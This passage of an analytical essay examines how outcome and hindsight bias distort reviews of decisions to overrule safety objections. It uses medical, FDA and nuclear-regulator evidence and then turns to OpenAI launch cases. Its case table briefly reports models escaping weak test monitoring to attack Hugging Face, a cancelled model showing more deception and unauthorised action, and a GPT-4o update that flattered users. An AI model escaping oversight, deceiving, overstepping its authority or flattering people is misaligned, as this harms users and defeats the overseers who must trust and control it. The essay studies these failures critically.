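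Unlike the 1988 students, most of these participants thought the result *should* count. Only 44 said it probably or definitely shouldn't. Those 44 still rated successes higher, with a *d* of 0.64, although with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.1. The rest arguably made no mistake by their own standards, since they were answering a broader question about how well things went. But a board or a public that thinks this way will still judge an override by its result, and its members may not mention the result when they explain their judgment. Only about one in six participants did so when explaining their rating.

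*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,058 Americans, also included the bypass case. The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death, and 1.64 and 1.04 when the same people answered again about four weeks later. The stated risk of death was 8% in the version that ended well and 2% in the version that ended badly, so this isn't a clean replication. But the lower risk should have favored the physician whose patient died, and that physician was still rated lower.

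Toubia and colleagues also had language models, mainly GPT-4.1-mini, answer as "digital twins" of the participants, using each person's other answers as a guide. The twins showed no outcome bias, but they approved of the physician whatever happened. A reviewer who approved every launch would show no outcome bias either, so this result is a poor reason to let an AI review launches. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the models may trust doctors more than people do. The models had also been told to imitate particular people, so showing no bias was a failure at the task, and it reveals little about how a newer model would behave if asked to judge a decision on its merits.

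### Experts judging other experts

People who review launches usually know the field, so studies of professionals are a closer match. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. For each case they wrote an otherwise identical version in which a temporary injury became permanent, or the reverse. Severity affected the verdict in 15 of the 21 pairs. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the injury was changed from temporary to permanent, and rose by 28 points with the opposite change.

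In *Investigators are human too*, Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025) had 212 people, including incident investigators, other healthcare staff and members of the public, read about three hospital incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. Only the harm to the patient varied. The average rating of staff responsibility, out of 5, rose slightly, from 2.99 when there was little or no harm to 3.16 for severe harm and 3.25 for a death. Ratings of how avoidable the incident was stayed at about 4 regardless of the harm.

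The result had a bigger effect on people's ratings of whether the incident deserved an investigation, which rose from 4.09 to 4.73. This could matter more for overrides than any shift in blame, because it affects which decisions anyone examines. If a developer reviews overrides only after something goes wrong, its reviews will mostly cover failures, and it won't learn whether the other overrides were careful or lucky.

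Lea and colleagues conclude that expertise in patient safety reduces outcome bias without removing it. Their figures are better evidence that the bias remains than that expertise reduces it. The 41 experts held staff less responsible than the public did, but this means they judged less harshly overall, and the result seems to have swayed them about as much as it swayed the public. Between the least harmful version and the fatal one, the share choosing a punitive recommendation rose from 14.6% to 24.4% among experts and from 25% to 34% among the public. The experts' increase was from 6 people to 10, so even this comparison is rough.

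### Careless decisions that end well

Most of these experiments compare a good ending with a bad one, so they can't show whether success raises a rating or failure lowers it. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, added a version with no ending. They asked 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, to judge four cases written to range from excellent to poor care. The table gives the share who called the care adequate in the three cases where the ending made a difference.

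| Case | Quality of care, by design | Good ending | No ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | Good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma | Below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain | Poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

When the care was good, a good outcome barely raised approval, but a bad one cut it by nearly half. When the care was poor, approval was already too low for a bad outcome to reduce it much, but a good outcome tripled it, from 8% to 24%. These figures suggest that knowing the result mostly lowers approval of careful people who are unlucky and raises approval of careless people who are lucky. The evidence for the increase is weaker, because the margins of error for 8% and 24% overlap slightly.

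In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the ending made no difference to the verdict. Plaum and colleagues suggest that the bad ending was so rare that every doctor recognised it as bad luck. Few overrides that end badly will be so clearly unlucky, so the case is weak evidence that sufficiently good reasoning protects an executive's decision from being judged by its result.

Near misses earn a good reputation in much the same way. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 doctors who supervise trainee GPs six written cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. In every case the trainee settled on one diagnosis and never considered or tested for the other. For example, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without thinking of a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovers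 on antibiotics, and in the other the patient has a clot and gets worse.

Supervisors gave the trainees an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so trainees who made the same oversight passed on average if the patient happened to have the disease they had guessed. The supervisors still noticed the fault when the patient recovered, making an average of 1.80 critical points against 2.35 when the patient was harmed, but they gave it less weight. A launch team that skips a test would probably also be judged more leniently if no harm followed.

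About 97% of the points in the supervisors' comments concerned the diagnostic process and almost none concerned what happened to the patient, so the comments did not reveal the bias. Marking the trainee again after writing the feedback did not change the supervisors' scores. Reviewers of an override could therefore discuss only the executives' reasoning and still reach their verdict because of the result.

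### How predictable the result seems afterwards

Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities, so their experiments didn't test for hindsight bias. Fischhoff found in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) that people who were told an event had happened judged it to have been more likely, whether or not the report was true. In one design from that time, described in the essay *Hindsight bias*, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and said what probability they would have given to each of four possible results. Four groups had each been told that a different result had really happened, and a fifth group wasn't told the result.

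Later studies leave this effect less well supported than outcome bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect, a correlation of 0.17. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One, with 890 people, succeeded, and two failed, including one from 2025.

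The effect was large in some of the Dutch cases, though. Plaum and colleagues also asked their doctors how likely a bad ending had been. For the abdominal pain, doctors who didn't know the ending said 15% on average, and those who had read the bad ending said 32%. For the chest pain, the figures were 49% and 62%. A good ending clearly lowered the estimate only for the chest pain, to 38%. There is therefore more evidence here that a disaster makes a risk look large in retrospect than that a launch without incident makes it look small.

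An error of this size could reverse the verdict on an override. In the running example, an executive who put the chance of a serious loss at 3% was right to launch, because that was below the 5% threshold. If the loss then occurs and a reviewer's estimate of the foreseeable risk doubles, as the doctors' did for the abdominal pain, the reviewer will put it at 6% and find the launch unjustified.

People may be able to undo some of the effect of knowing the result when asked to. In one experiment in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who judged an event in hindsight gave it an average probability of 59%. When the instructions then told them to judge it as they would have in foresight, the average fell to 49%. Yet van Sassen and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, say that warning reviewers about the influence of a known result has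 not worked. Explicitly asking people what probability they would have given beforehand may work better than a general warning to be fair, but these two findings are not enough to settle the question.

### When a result is fair evidence

A judge sometimes has good reason to consider the result. Baron and Hershey divide the relevant information into what only the decision maker knew, what only the judge knows, and what both know. The result adds nothing to the case for or against the decision if the judge knows everything the decision maker knew, but if the judge knows less, it is a clue to what is missing. For example, a judge who can't see the decision maker's estimate of a risk may reasonably suppose that it was higher if the harm occurred than if it didn't. Baron and Hershey add that results are especially useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their judges about what they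 knew.

Outsiders who judge an AI launch are usually in this position. They rarely see the objection, the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation or the chief executive's estimate of the risk. A journalist can therefore sensibly treat a disaster as a sign of bad reasoning, and by the earlier arithmetic a harmful launch can be much stronger evidence than a harmless one. A board member with the complete file has less excuse for judging by the result. A developer that keeps its reasons private can't reasonably complain of outcome bias, because it has left outsiders with little else to judge by.

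People also learn about the world from results. They can learn something about a deck by drawing a red card if they don't already know its mix, and a new AI model is much more like a deck of unknown mix than an ordinary one. After a disaster, executives should raise their estimate of the risk for the next launch. But they didn't have that estimate when they made the earlier decision, so it doesn't affect whether they reasoned well then.

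Some of the medical findings may partly reflect fair inference of this kind. Caplan's anaesthetists worked from written cases, so they could reasonably have taken a permanent injury as a sign of a worse lapse than the text described. The same goes for the Dutch doctors. Lea and colleagues asked about responsibility, and Baron and Hershey point out that people may take this as a question about deserved blame, which can reasonably rise with the damage. These studies therefore probably overstate the error, though nobody can say by how much.

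This defence can't apply to the roulette wheel, where the gap was large. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey told participants that the physician who made the decision never carried out the operation and knew nothing beyond what was on the page. They then counted only the ratings of people who agreed that the result was irrelevant. A smaller gap remained, of 2.9 points on the 60-point scale. Some of the people who thought results should count had stranger reasons than missing information. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions", which seems to treat luck as a skill that future patients could rely on.

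### From written cases to launch reviews

None of these experiments involved an AI launch. Their participants read a short case, gave a rating and faced no consequences, whereas a real review may take weeks and involve documents, lawyers and colleagues who disagree. The extra information in a real review could weaken the bias, but pressure to blame somebody could strengthen it. Lea and colleagues tested people individually and note that a team might do better or add its own errors. In their experience, though, one person does most of the analysis even when a team signs the report.

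The cases were also simpler than a launch, which probably makes the bias look smaller. The bypass case gives the risk of death as 8%, and nobody in the story disputes it. In an override, people often disagree about the size of the risk, so hindsight bias can distort their estimate of it before outcome bias distorts their verdict. Baron and Hershey expected the two biases together to do more damage than either alone.

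The experiments also don't include an objector. Nobody in the bypass case warns the physician not to operate. Baron and Hershey found some evidence that a patient's death makes the arguments against operating seem more important, but only for some of the decisions they tested. A written objection to a launch is the same kind of argument, and it may describe the harm in detail. After a disaster, it could make the executives look worse than if nobody had objected, and after a year without incident, it could make the objector look like someone who panics. Both effects seem likely, but these experiments didn't test either.

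Finally, the participants were judging other people, while at a developer, the executives who overruled an objection may be the first to review that decision. Baron and Hershey didn't study how people judge themselves, but they cite older experiments in which unforeseeable consequences changed how people felt about their own choices. They suggest that people who judge themselves by outcomes may end up "becoming smug in their success". An executive who has overruled three objections without harm may feel entitled to overrule a fourth, even if the first three launches were near misses.

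## How often objections hold up in medicine, drug regulation and nuclear safety

The experiments on outcome bias did not include an objector, so they can't show how often objectors are right. Medicine, drug regulation and nuclear safety have better records. Hospitals have the most records, because their prescribing software issues thousands of alerts and logs how doctors respond. The US drug regulator consults outside experts who vote in public, and the US nuclear regulator has a formal procedure for employees who think it has made a mistake.

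### Alerts that doctors dismiss

When a doctor enters a prescription, the software may warn that the new drug interacts dangerously with one the patient already takes. The doctor can change the order or override the warning, and doctors usually override it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that clinicians in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals overrode 60% of 24,849 drug-interaction alerts between 2009 and 2011. Doctors in the emergency department described in *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* overrode 64% of 102,887 alerts. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital, who overrode 69% of 199 alerts (*Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*).

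An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were justified, so the researchers in the Harvard-affiliated practices examined individual cases. They drew eight overrides at random from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. Even in this group, they judged 338 of the 496 overrides appropriate, or 68%. Of the other 158, 45 put the patient at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 at risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of a chemical that carries signals between nerves. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and without that screening the share of appropriate overrides would probably have been higher.

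*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports much worse results for the alerts themselves. Only 7.3% of 382 alerts were clinically relevant, meaning that they suited the patient's condition and helped the physician. But the study covered 20 types of alert chosen because physicians often override them, and it excluded alerts whose relevance was hard to judge. The share of overrides that are justified depends heavily on which alerts a hospital switches on, so no single figure applies across medicine.

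The same researchers counted an order as an override if the doctor left it unchanged. Many doctors cancelled the order and then entered it again, so the researchers also counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours. Similarly, if a developer postpones a launch for a week after an objection and then releases the same model with the same safeguards, a count of its overrides should include that launch.

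An alert can be worth showing even when the doctor is right to override it. For example, a doctor might accept that two drugs interact, prescribe both because the patient needs both, and order extra blood tests. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, assessed alerts and overrides separately in Saudi hospitals, and also looked at how clinicians documented their reasons for overriding.

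### Whether the bad overrides hurt more patients

Wong and colleagues counted adverse drug events after overrides of these alerts, including both definite events, in which a drug harmed the patient, and potential ones, in which it could have. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides, about six times the rate for appropriate ones (2.74 per 100). *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of research on the alerts, reports these figures.

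That is encouraging for judging overrides by their reasoning, since the ones experts thought badly reasoned also led to more trouble. But the ratio may overstate this link. Someone who thinks an override was dangerous will probably also think it could have caused harm, so the count of potential events isn't fully independent of the verdict. And if the reviewers knew which patients had suffered, outcome bias could have led them to judge those overrides inappropriate.

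If we take the figures at face value, we can combine them with the Harvard-affiliated ones to illustrate what a reviewer learns from a result. This is only an illustration, because the two sets come from different places. Suppose clinicians override 1,000 alerts, 68.2% of them appropriately, and no override leads to more than one event.

| | Followed by an event | No event |
|---|---|---|
| 682 appropriate overrides | 19 | 663 |
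| 318 inappropriate overrides | 52 | 266 |

Of the 318 inappropriate overrides, 266, or about five in six, passed without an event. A hospital that reviewed only the overrides followed by an event would look mostly at inappropriate ones but would miss those 266. The chance that any one override was inappropriate is 32% before the outcome is known, rises to about 74% if an event follows, and falls only to 29% if none does. The invented launch figures earlier showed the same pattern, but these figures come from patients.

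### What happens when warnings are usually wrong

Doctors who see too many unimportant alerts may start dismissing the important ones too, which researchers call *alert fatigue*. A high override rate is poor evidence of it. If only 7% of a hospital's alerts are important, a doctor who considers each one carefully should override about 93% of them, and a doctor who overrides only 64% is probably changing some prescriptions for no good reason. Better evidence of fatigue would be doctors overriding more of the important alerts as the number of unimportant ones grows.

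The emergency department figures are consistent with fatigue. Residents, the doctors still in training, received 90% of the alerts and overrode 64% of them, while senior faculty overrode 56%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors, but senior doctors may have better judgment or prescribe differently. Doctors also overrode 57% of alerts for the sickest patients, compared with 69% for the least sick. This fits the expected-cost comparison, under which doctors should override less often when more is at stake, although alerts about very sick patients may also be right more often.

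Tornado warnings offer a harder test, because people die when they ignore a correct one. Over one five-year period, 74% of American tornado warnings were false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) modelled casualties from tornadoes since 1986 and found more of them in areas where recent warnings had more often been false. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that a tornado is more likely to kill people in an area with an above-average false-alarm rate.

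*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a study of residents of the south-eastern United States, found that neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings nor its number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their guesses at the local false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the real one. People who believed false alarms were more common were *more* likely to shelter. These findings are evidence against the obvious explanation, that residents stop taking cover.

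It is hard to see how a false-alarm ratio could change residents' behavior if they don't know it. Places with many false alarms may differ in some way that Simmons and Sutter's model missed, or people may behave differently in a storm from how they tell researchers they would. I wouldn't treat the extra casualties as proof of warning fatigue, but deaths are harder to explain away than questionnaire answers.

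The idea that repeated false alarms make people stop listening fails for residents, but it is more plausible inside a company, where a few executives see every objection and remember what came of it. They therefore know a reviewer's record far better than a household knows its county's.

Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less readily, but they then miss more tornadoes unless their skill improves. The Christian Science Monitor reported that they had raised their threshold for issuing a warning by 2017. Their skill hadn't changed, so they missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. False alarms also take up people's time, even if everyone keeps heeding them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under warnings between 1996 and 2004, worth $2.7 billion. Those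 warnings covered whole counties. The paper proposes drawing the warning around the storm instead, which spares people who were never in danger and still warns everyone in its path. Likewise, an objection to one feature of a model addresses the risk without holding up the rest of the launch.

### When the drug regulator departs from its advisers

Software alerts follow rules and use little information about the patient, whereas the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets its advice from people. The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a question such as whether to approve a drug, and then make its own decision, much as OpenAI's chief executive can after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group.

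*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined all 376 FDA advisory committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 that held a vote. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, or in roughly 80 cases, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds*. It did so less often when committee members agreed with one another. No other factor tested, such as how favourably members of the public spoke, was statistically linked to the FDA's departures.

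In most of the disagreements, the FDA was more cautious than its committees, whereas an AI company that overrules a safety objection is less cautious than the objector. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA tended to be less willing than its committees to approve new products or new uses for existing ones, which they call conservative. But the FDA was also less willing to make safety changes its committees wanted, and in those cases the committees were more cautious.

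Approving a drug that an advisory committee voted against is the closest equivalent to launching over an objection. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* describes a study of 482 new drugs that the FDA approved, 114 of which went to a committee first. Committees had voted against 10 of those 114 (9%), including eteplirsen, for a muscle-wasting disease, and aducanumab, for Alzheimer's disease. The study left out drugs that the FDA turned down, so 9% is not the share of negative votes that the FDA overrules.

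A later analysis by Daval and colleagues, reported in *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023), found that the FDA still usually agrees when a committee favours approval. The larger change is that it consults committees less often. They reviewed 59% of the drugs it approved in 2011 but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. An organisation can have almost no overrides because it rarely seeks advice, so a developer that reports few overrides should also report how many launches its reviewers examined.

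These counts measure disagreement and don't show which side was right. The FDA can track what an approved drug does to patients, but a drug it keeps off the market leaves no record of the people it would have helped or harmed.

### Dissent at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, is an even closer match because the objectors are its own technical staff and they worry about rare disasters. An employee who disagrees with a document still under review can file a non-concurrence. Once the agency has taken a position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), which a panel studies before a senior official decides.

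Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) seldom file formal objections, which the agency calls differing professional opinions. NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004, or two or three a year at an agency that makes hundreds or thousands of decisions annually. The agency had decided 24 of them, and one filer had withdrawn. It didn't report how many of the 24 led to a change.

*Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), an older NRC review, comes closer to giving a success rate. A panel read all 47 dissents filed since 1994 to find employees who deserved recognition for them. It judged that six had already received enough and recommended seven more. Two of those seven had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions". So at least 4% of the dissents changed a decision, and 28% made a contribution that the agency thought worth recognising. The share that succeeded at least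 in part could be higher or lower than 28%, because the agency could recognise a dissent that failed or overlook one that achieved a small change.

Filers disagree about how well the system works. For its *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), the NRC Office of the Inspector General interviewed 27 employees with experience of the program, and only nine believed the agency had directly addressed their issue. In the NRC's 2014 survey, seven of nine filers said the process had added value to the final decision. But that survey reached only filers who still worked at the NRC, and the unhappiest may have left.

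Counting successful objections would be hard even if every file were public. One DPO concerned the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, where an emergency generator had broken. The panel found that NRC staff had not properly documented the basis for several key judgments in allowing a 21-day outage. *NRC's Decision Making*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, sums up the case in its subtitle as "18 Reasons Why You Are Right, but Wrong". According to the same group's *Obstruction of Injustice*, an employee argued that the NRC had been too strict with the Cooper plant because five violations cited by inspectors broke no actual requirement, and the panel agreed. That dissent succeeded, but it wasn't a safety objection. The inspector general also found a case in which a panel recommended improvements and the office director accepted them, but the division director then ignored them.

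Some objections never reach a panel. In a study of reprisals released in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), about a third of employees thought using the dissent procedures hurt careers. About 15% would be unwilling to use them, and 82% of that group, or roughly one employee in eight overall, gave negative consequences as the reason. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, warns against judging success or failure by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. Managers interviewed for that project largely agreed that they would keep the procedures even if no dissent ever changed a decision, because employees would still get a formal answer.

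Managers sometimes overrule their experts on serious matters. *Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings*, a 2017 investigation by Chase and Hopkins, describes a dispute over backup valves at two Illinois nuclear plants. After two years of work, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) concluded that the plants' owner, Exelon, had never done the tests needed to prove that the valves would work, and ordered it to do them. Exelon appealed, and the agency's executive director cancelled the order. The NRC said the issue had "minimal safety significance", which may be true.

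The NRC and the industry also defend their record by pointing out that the country has had no major nuclear accident since 1979. Dividing three by the number of trials, as before, shows that 38 years without a major accident are compatible with a nearly 8% chance of one each year. The record is therefore weak evidence about accidents in general, and even weaker evidence about one set of valves.

In March 2026 the NRC sped up the procedures. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the agency now aims to settle a DPO in 11 to 21 business days, down from an earlier target of 135, and that it first ranks each dissent by safety significance. Its executive director for operations, Mike King, said that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant". Faster answers help because they make objections easier to take seriously. The ranking is risky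 because the two sides often disagree about whether a problem is significant, as they did over the valves.

### Why a developer can't simply borrow these rates

Even if doctors are right to dismiss most prescribing alerts, that is weak evidence that most AI safety objections are dispensable. An alert takes no effort to raise and comes from a rule that fires for every similar patient. A tester who signs an objection after three weeks with a model has much more specific evidence and, at some companies, may be risking their career. The drug committees are a better comparison, and the decision maker sided with those experts 78% of the time.

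A developer also couldn't calculate its own rate precisely. The 68% figure from the Harvard-affiliated practices is based on 496 overrides, so its margin of error is about four percentage points, or somewhat more because each clinician supplied eight overrides. If a developer had overruled 12 objections and an expert panel approved of eight of those decisions, the true share could be from about 35% to 90%.

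Feedback is also slower. Forecasters know within an hour whether a tornado came, and hospitals can often see a drug reaction within days, but a flood that would test a reactor's defences may not come for a century. Feedback on AI launches falls somewhere in between. Attackers may find a weak filter within a week, but a model's help with a rare and terrible crime might never be discovered, so experience is least likely to settle the objections with the most at stake.

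Expert panels also need something to judge against. Reviewers of prescriptions can look up which drugs interact and how badly. At Palo Verde, the panel could compare the owner's risk model, which assumed that no other safety equipment would be out of service, with the NRC's written guidance and find them inconsistent. A panel reviewing an AI launch under OpenAI's rules would have to apply the standard "sufficiently minimize", which is not quantified. It could more easily check whether the executives had tested the particular weakness the objector described and given a reason for going ahead.

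## AI models launched over warnings, and models held back

A panel would need documents that AI companies rarely publish in order to check whether executives tested the weakness an objector described and gave a reason for going ahead. Leaks and company posts have revealed enough to attempt this check on six decisions, all at OpenAI. Some of the warnings were complaints about how staff ran the tests, and in one case the testers could only say that something felt wrong. None of the six is known to be a simple case of the chief executive launching a model against the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

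| Case | Warning | Decision, and the reason given | What followed | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI's own staff feared misuse | OpenAI heeded it and released the model in stages | Little visible misuse, and two students matched the model within months | What an immediate full release would have done |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Some staff doubted that its answers were good enough | Executives launched it as a "research preview", to learn from use | Very fast growth | Whether anyone objected on safety grounds |
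| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Staff complained that one week was too short for the safety tests | Leaders kept the date, and OpenAI said the week was enough | No catastrophe, but a lawsuit in 2025 over a user's death | Whether longer tests would have found anything |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off | OpenAI launched because trial users liked it | The model flattered users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days | How many people it hurt, and how often testers had felt the same about sound updates |
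| Monitoring of tests, 2026 | Two employees wrote that monitoring during tests was too weak | Executives replied that testing had to move fast to release on time | Models broke out and attacked Hugging Face and others | Whether better monitoring would have stopped them |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Researchers found more deception and more unauthorised action | OpenAI heeded it and cancelled the release | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November | How much harm the cancelled model would have done |

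### GPT-2 and the case that warnings are overblown

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write a few coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It withheld the full version because it feared misuse, and gave a few news outlets a limited demonstration. Many academic researchers thought the danger was exaggerated, and some suspected a publicity stunt. One AI publication ran an open letter urging OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released larger versions in steps and the full one that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

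The feared harm from GPT-2 didn't arrive. When a company acts on a warning and nothing bad happens, either the danger was small or the precaution worked. GPT-2 is unusual because later events help show which. Two students matched its performance within months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, so the ability was spreading whatever OpenAI did. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, so the staged release can't explain the lack of harm in the years after that. At most, it explains the first nine months, plus any benefit from the extra time it gave people who fight spam and propaganda.

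So GPT-2 was probably a false alarm, but that doesn't make the delay a mistake. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so waiting nine months did it little harm, although outside researchers lost some time with the model. Publishing a model's weights also can't be undone. If the staff thought serious misuse would do a hundred times as much harm as waiting, and that waiting would remove the risk, a chance of such misuse above 1% was enough to justify holding the model back.

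The argument over GPT-2 resumed in 2025, when OpenAI published a post on its approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected powerful AI to arrive in a sudden jump. It had since come to see progress as continuous, which is a reason to release models and learn from how people use them.

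Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research who had worked on the GPT-2 release, said this was false. He wrote that "none of it" was based on expecting a sudden jump. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned each time, so in his view GPT-2 was an early example of the approach OpenAI was now contrasting it with. Many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

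Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Brundage was defending his own work, and OpenAI was explaining why it now releases more readily. OpenAI was also writing six years after the 2019 decision and knew how it had turned out, so its judgment of the people who made it may reflect outcome bias.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought the post encouraged treating concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them". The threshold formula shows how demanding that would be. Suppose "overwhelming" means a 90% chance of harm, and a 1% risk would remain after a delay. Launching whenever the risk is below 90% is right only if the delay does at least 89% as much damage as the harm itself. That might be true when the harm is a chatbot's clumsy jokes, but nobody would defend it for a model that helps people break into computers.

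### ChatGPT and a doubt about something else

ChatGPT is the other success that people cite against those who worry. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the company's podcast in 2025 that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions the night before launch and found only about half the answers acceptable. Staff were still debating whether to go ahead. OpenAI released it as a research preview, and it became one of the fastest-growing products ever.

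But as Chen told it, this was a doubt about quality. ChatGPT's success largely resolved that doubt, since millions of people evidently found the answers good enough. That success doesn't show whether the product was safe, so citing it as proof that safety objections are overblown confuses quality with safety. There may have been safety objections too, but if so, they haven't become public in enough detail to judge.

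The board didn't act as a formal check on the launch either. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in 2024 that the board had learned of it from Twitter, which would have left the directors no chance to stop the launch beforehand.

An executive could still have defended the launch on its merits. OpenAI had sold developers access to closely related models for months, so holding back the chatbot would have removed only part of the risk. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests, and unlike the safeguards for GPT-2, these stayed in place. They could explain some of the mild result, but nobody has run the comparison that would show how much.

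### GPT-4o and how long to wait before judging

GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, was the company's first big chance to use its Preparedness Framework. Three people told The Washington Post that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests for catastrophic risks to meet the leaders' launch date. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. Testers then squeezed the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

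OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests, speaking anonymously, said that a week had been enough for them but that the timing was "squeezed" and "just not the best way to do it". He also described preparations that the complaint doesn't mention. The team had done dry runs for weeks and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

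That fallback is the best evidence that the executives reasoned well. It meant that a bad test result wouldn't have forced them to choose between cancelling the launch and ignoring the result, so the party invitations mattered less than they seem to. OpenAI also held back GPT-4o's voice feature for further safety tests, which partly addressed concerns about haste. The review was the weak point. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results, and a hurried committee is less likely to notice what a test has missed.

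GPT-4o passed its safety tests, as the employees who complained that the testing was too short had expected. Passing doesn't show that the testing was long enough. Checking that would require rerunning the tests without a deadline to see whether the extra weeks turned up anything new, and no such comparison is public.

The GPT-4o launch looked worse a year later than it had in the summer of 2024, when the complaint could easily have looked like office politics. An update to the model went badly wrong in April 2025. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that the company rushed GPT-4o's safety testing.

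How much should a quiet period after a launch reassure anyone? Suppose an outsider gives even odds that a newly launched model has a serious flaw, and that such a flaw takes a year on average to cause visible harm, with the same chance of surfacing each month.

| Time without visible harm | Chance that a flawed model would stay quiet this long | Remaining chance that the model is flawed |
|---|---|---|
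| 3 months | 78% | 44% |
| 1 year | 37% | 27% |
| 2 years | 14% | 12% |

Three months without visible problems hardly change the odds of a flaw. If the flaw took ten years on average to appear, those months would lower the outsider's estimate only from 50% to about 49%.

Assuming a steady monthly chance also makes the launch look too safe, because people change how they use a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company hadn't seen as much even a year earlier. A risk that was small in May 2024 could grow while the model stayed much the same, so a reviewer who stopped checking after six quiet months would have missed the period when this riskier use became common.

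Still, the later trouble doesn't show that the staff's complaints in 2024 were right. The tests they crammed into a week were for catastrophic risks, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks, and nothing public suggests that GPT-4o caused harm of that kind. The later trouble was that it was sometimes bad for people who confided in it, and a month of testing for bioweapons wouldn't have found that. The later events do support a broader suspicion that the company was in too much of a hurry, but people can easily mistake that suspicion for evidence about the staff's specific complaint.

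### The update that trial users liked

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

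According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update did well in automated tests, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while the rest keep the old one. Some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite their concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

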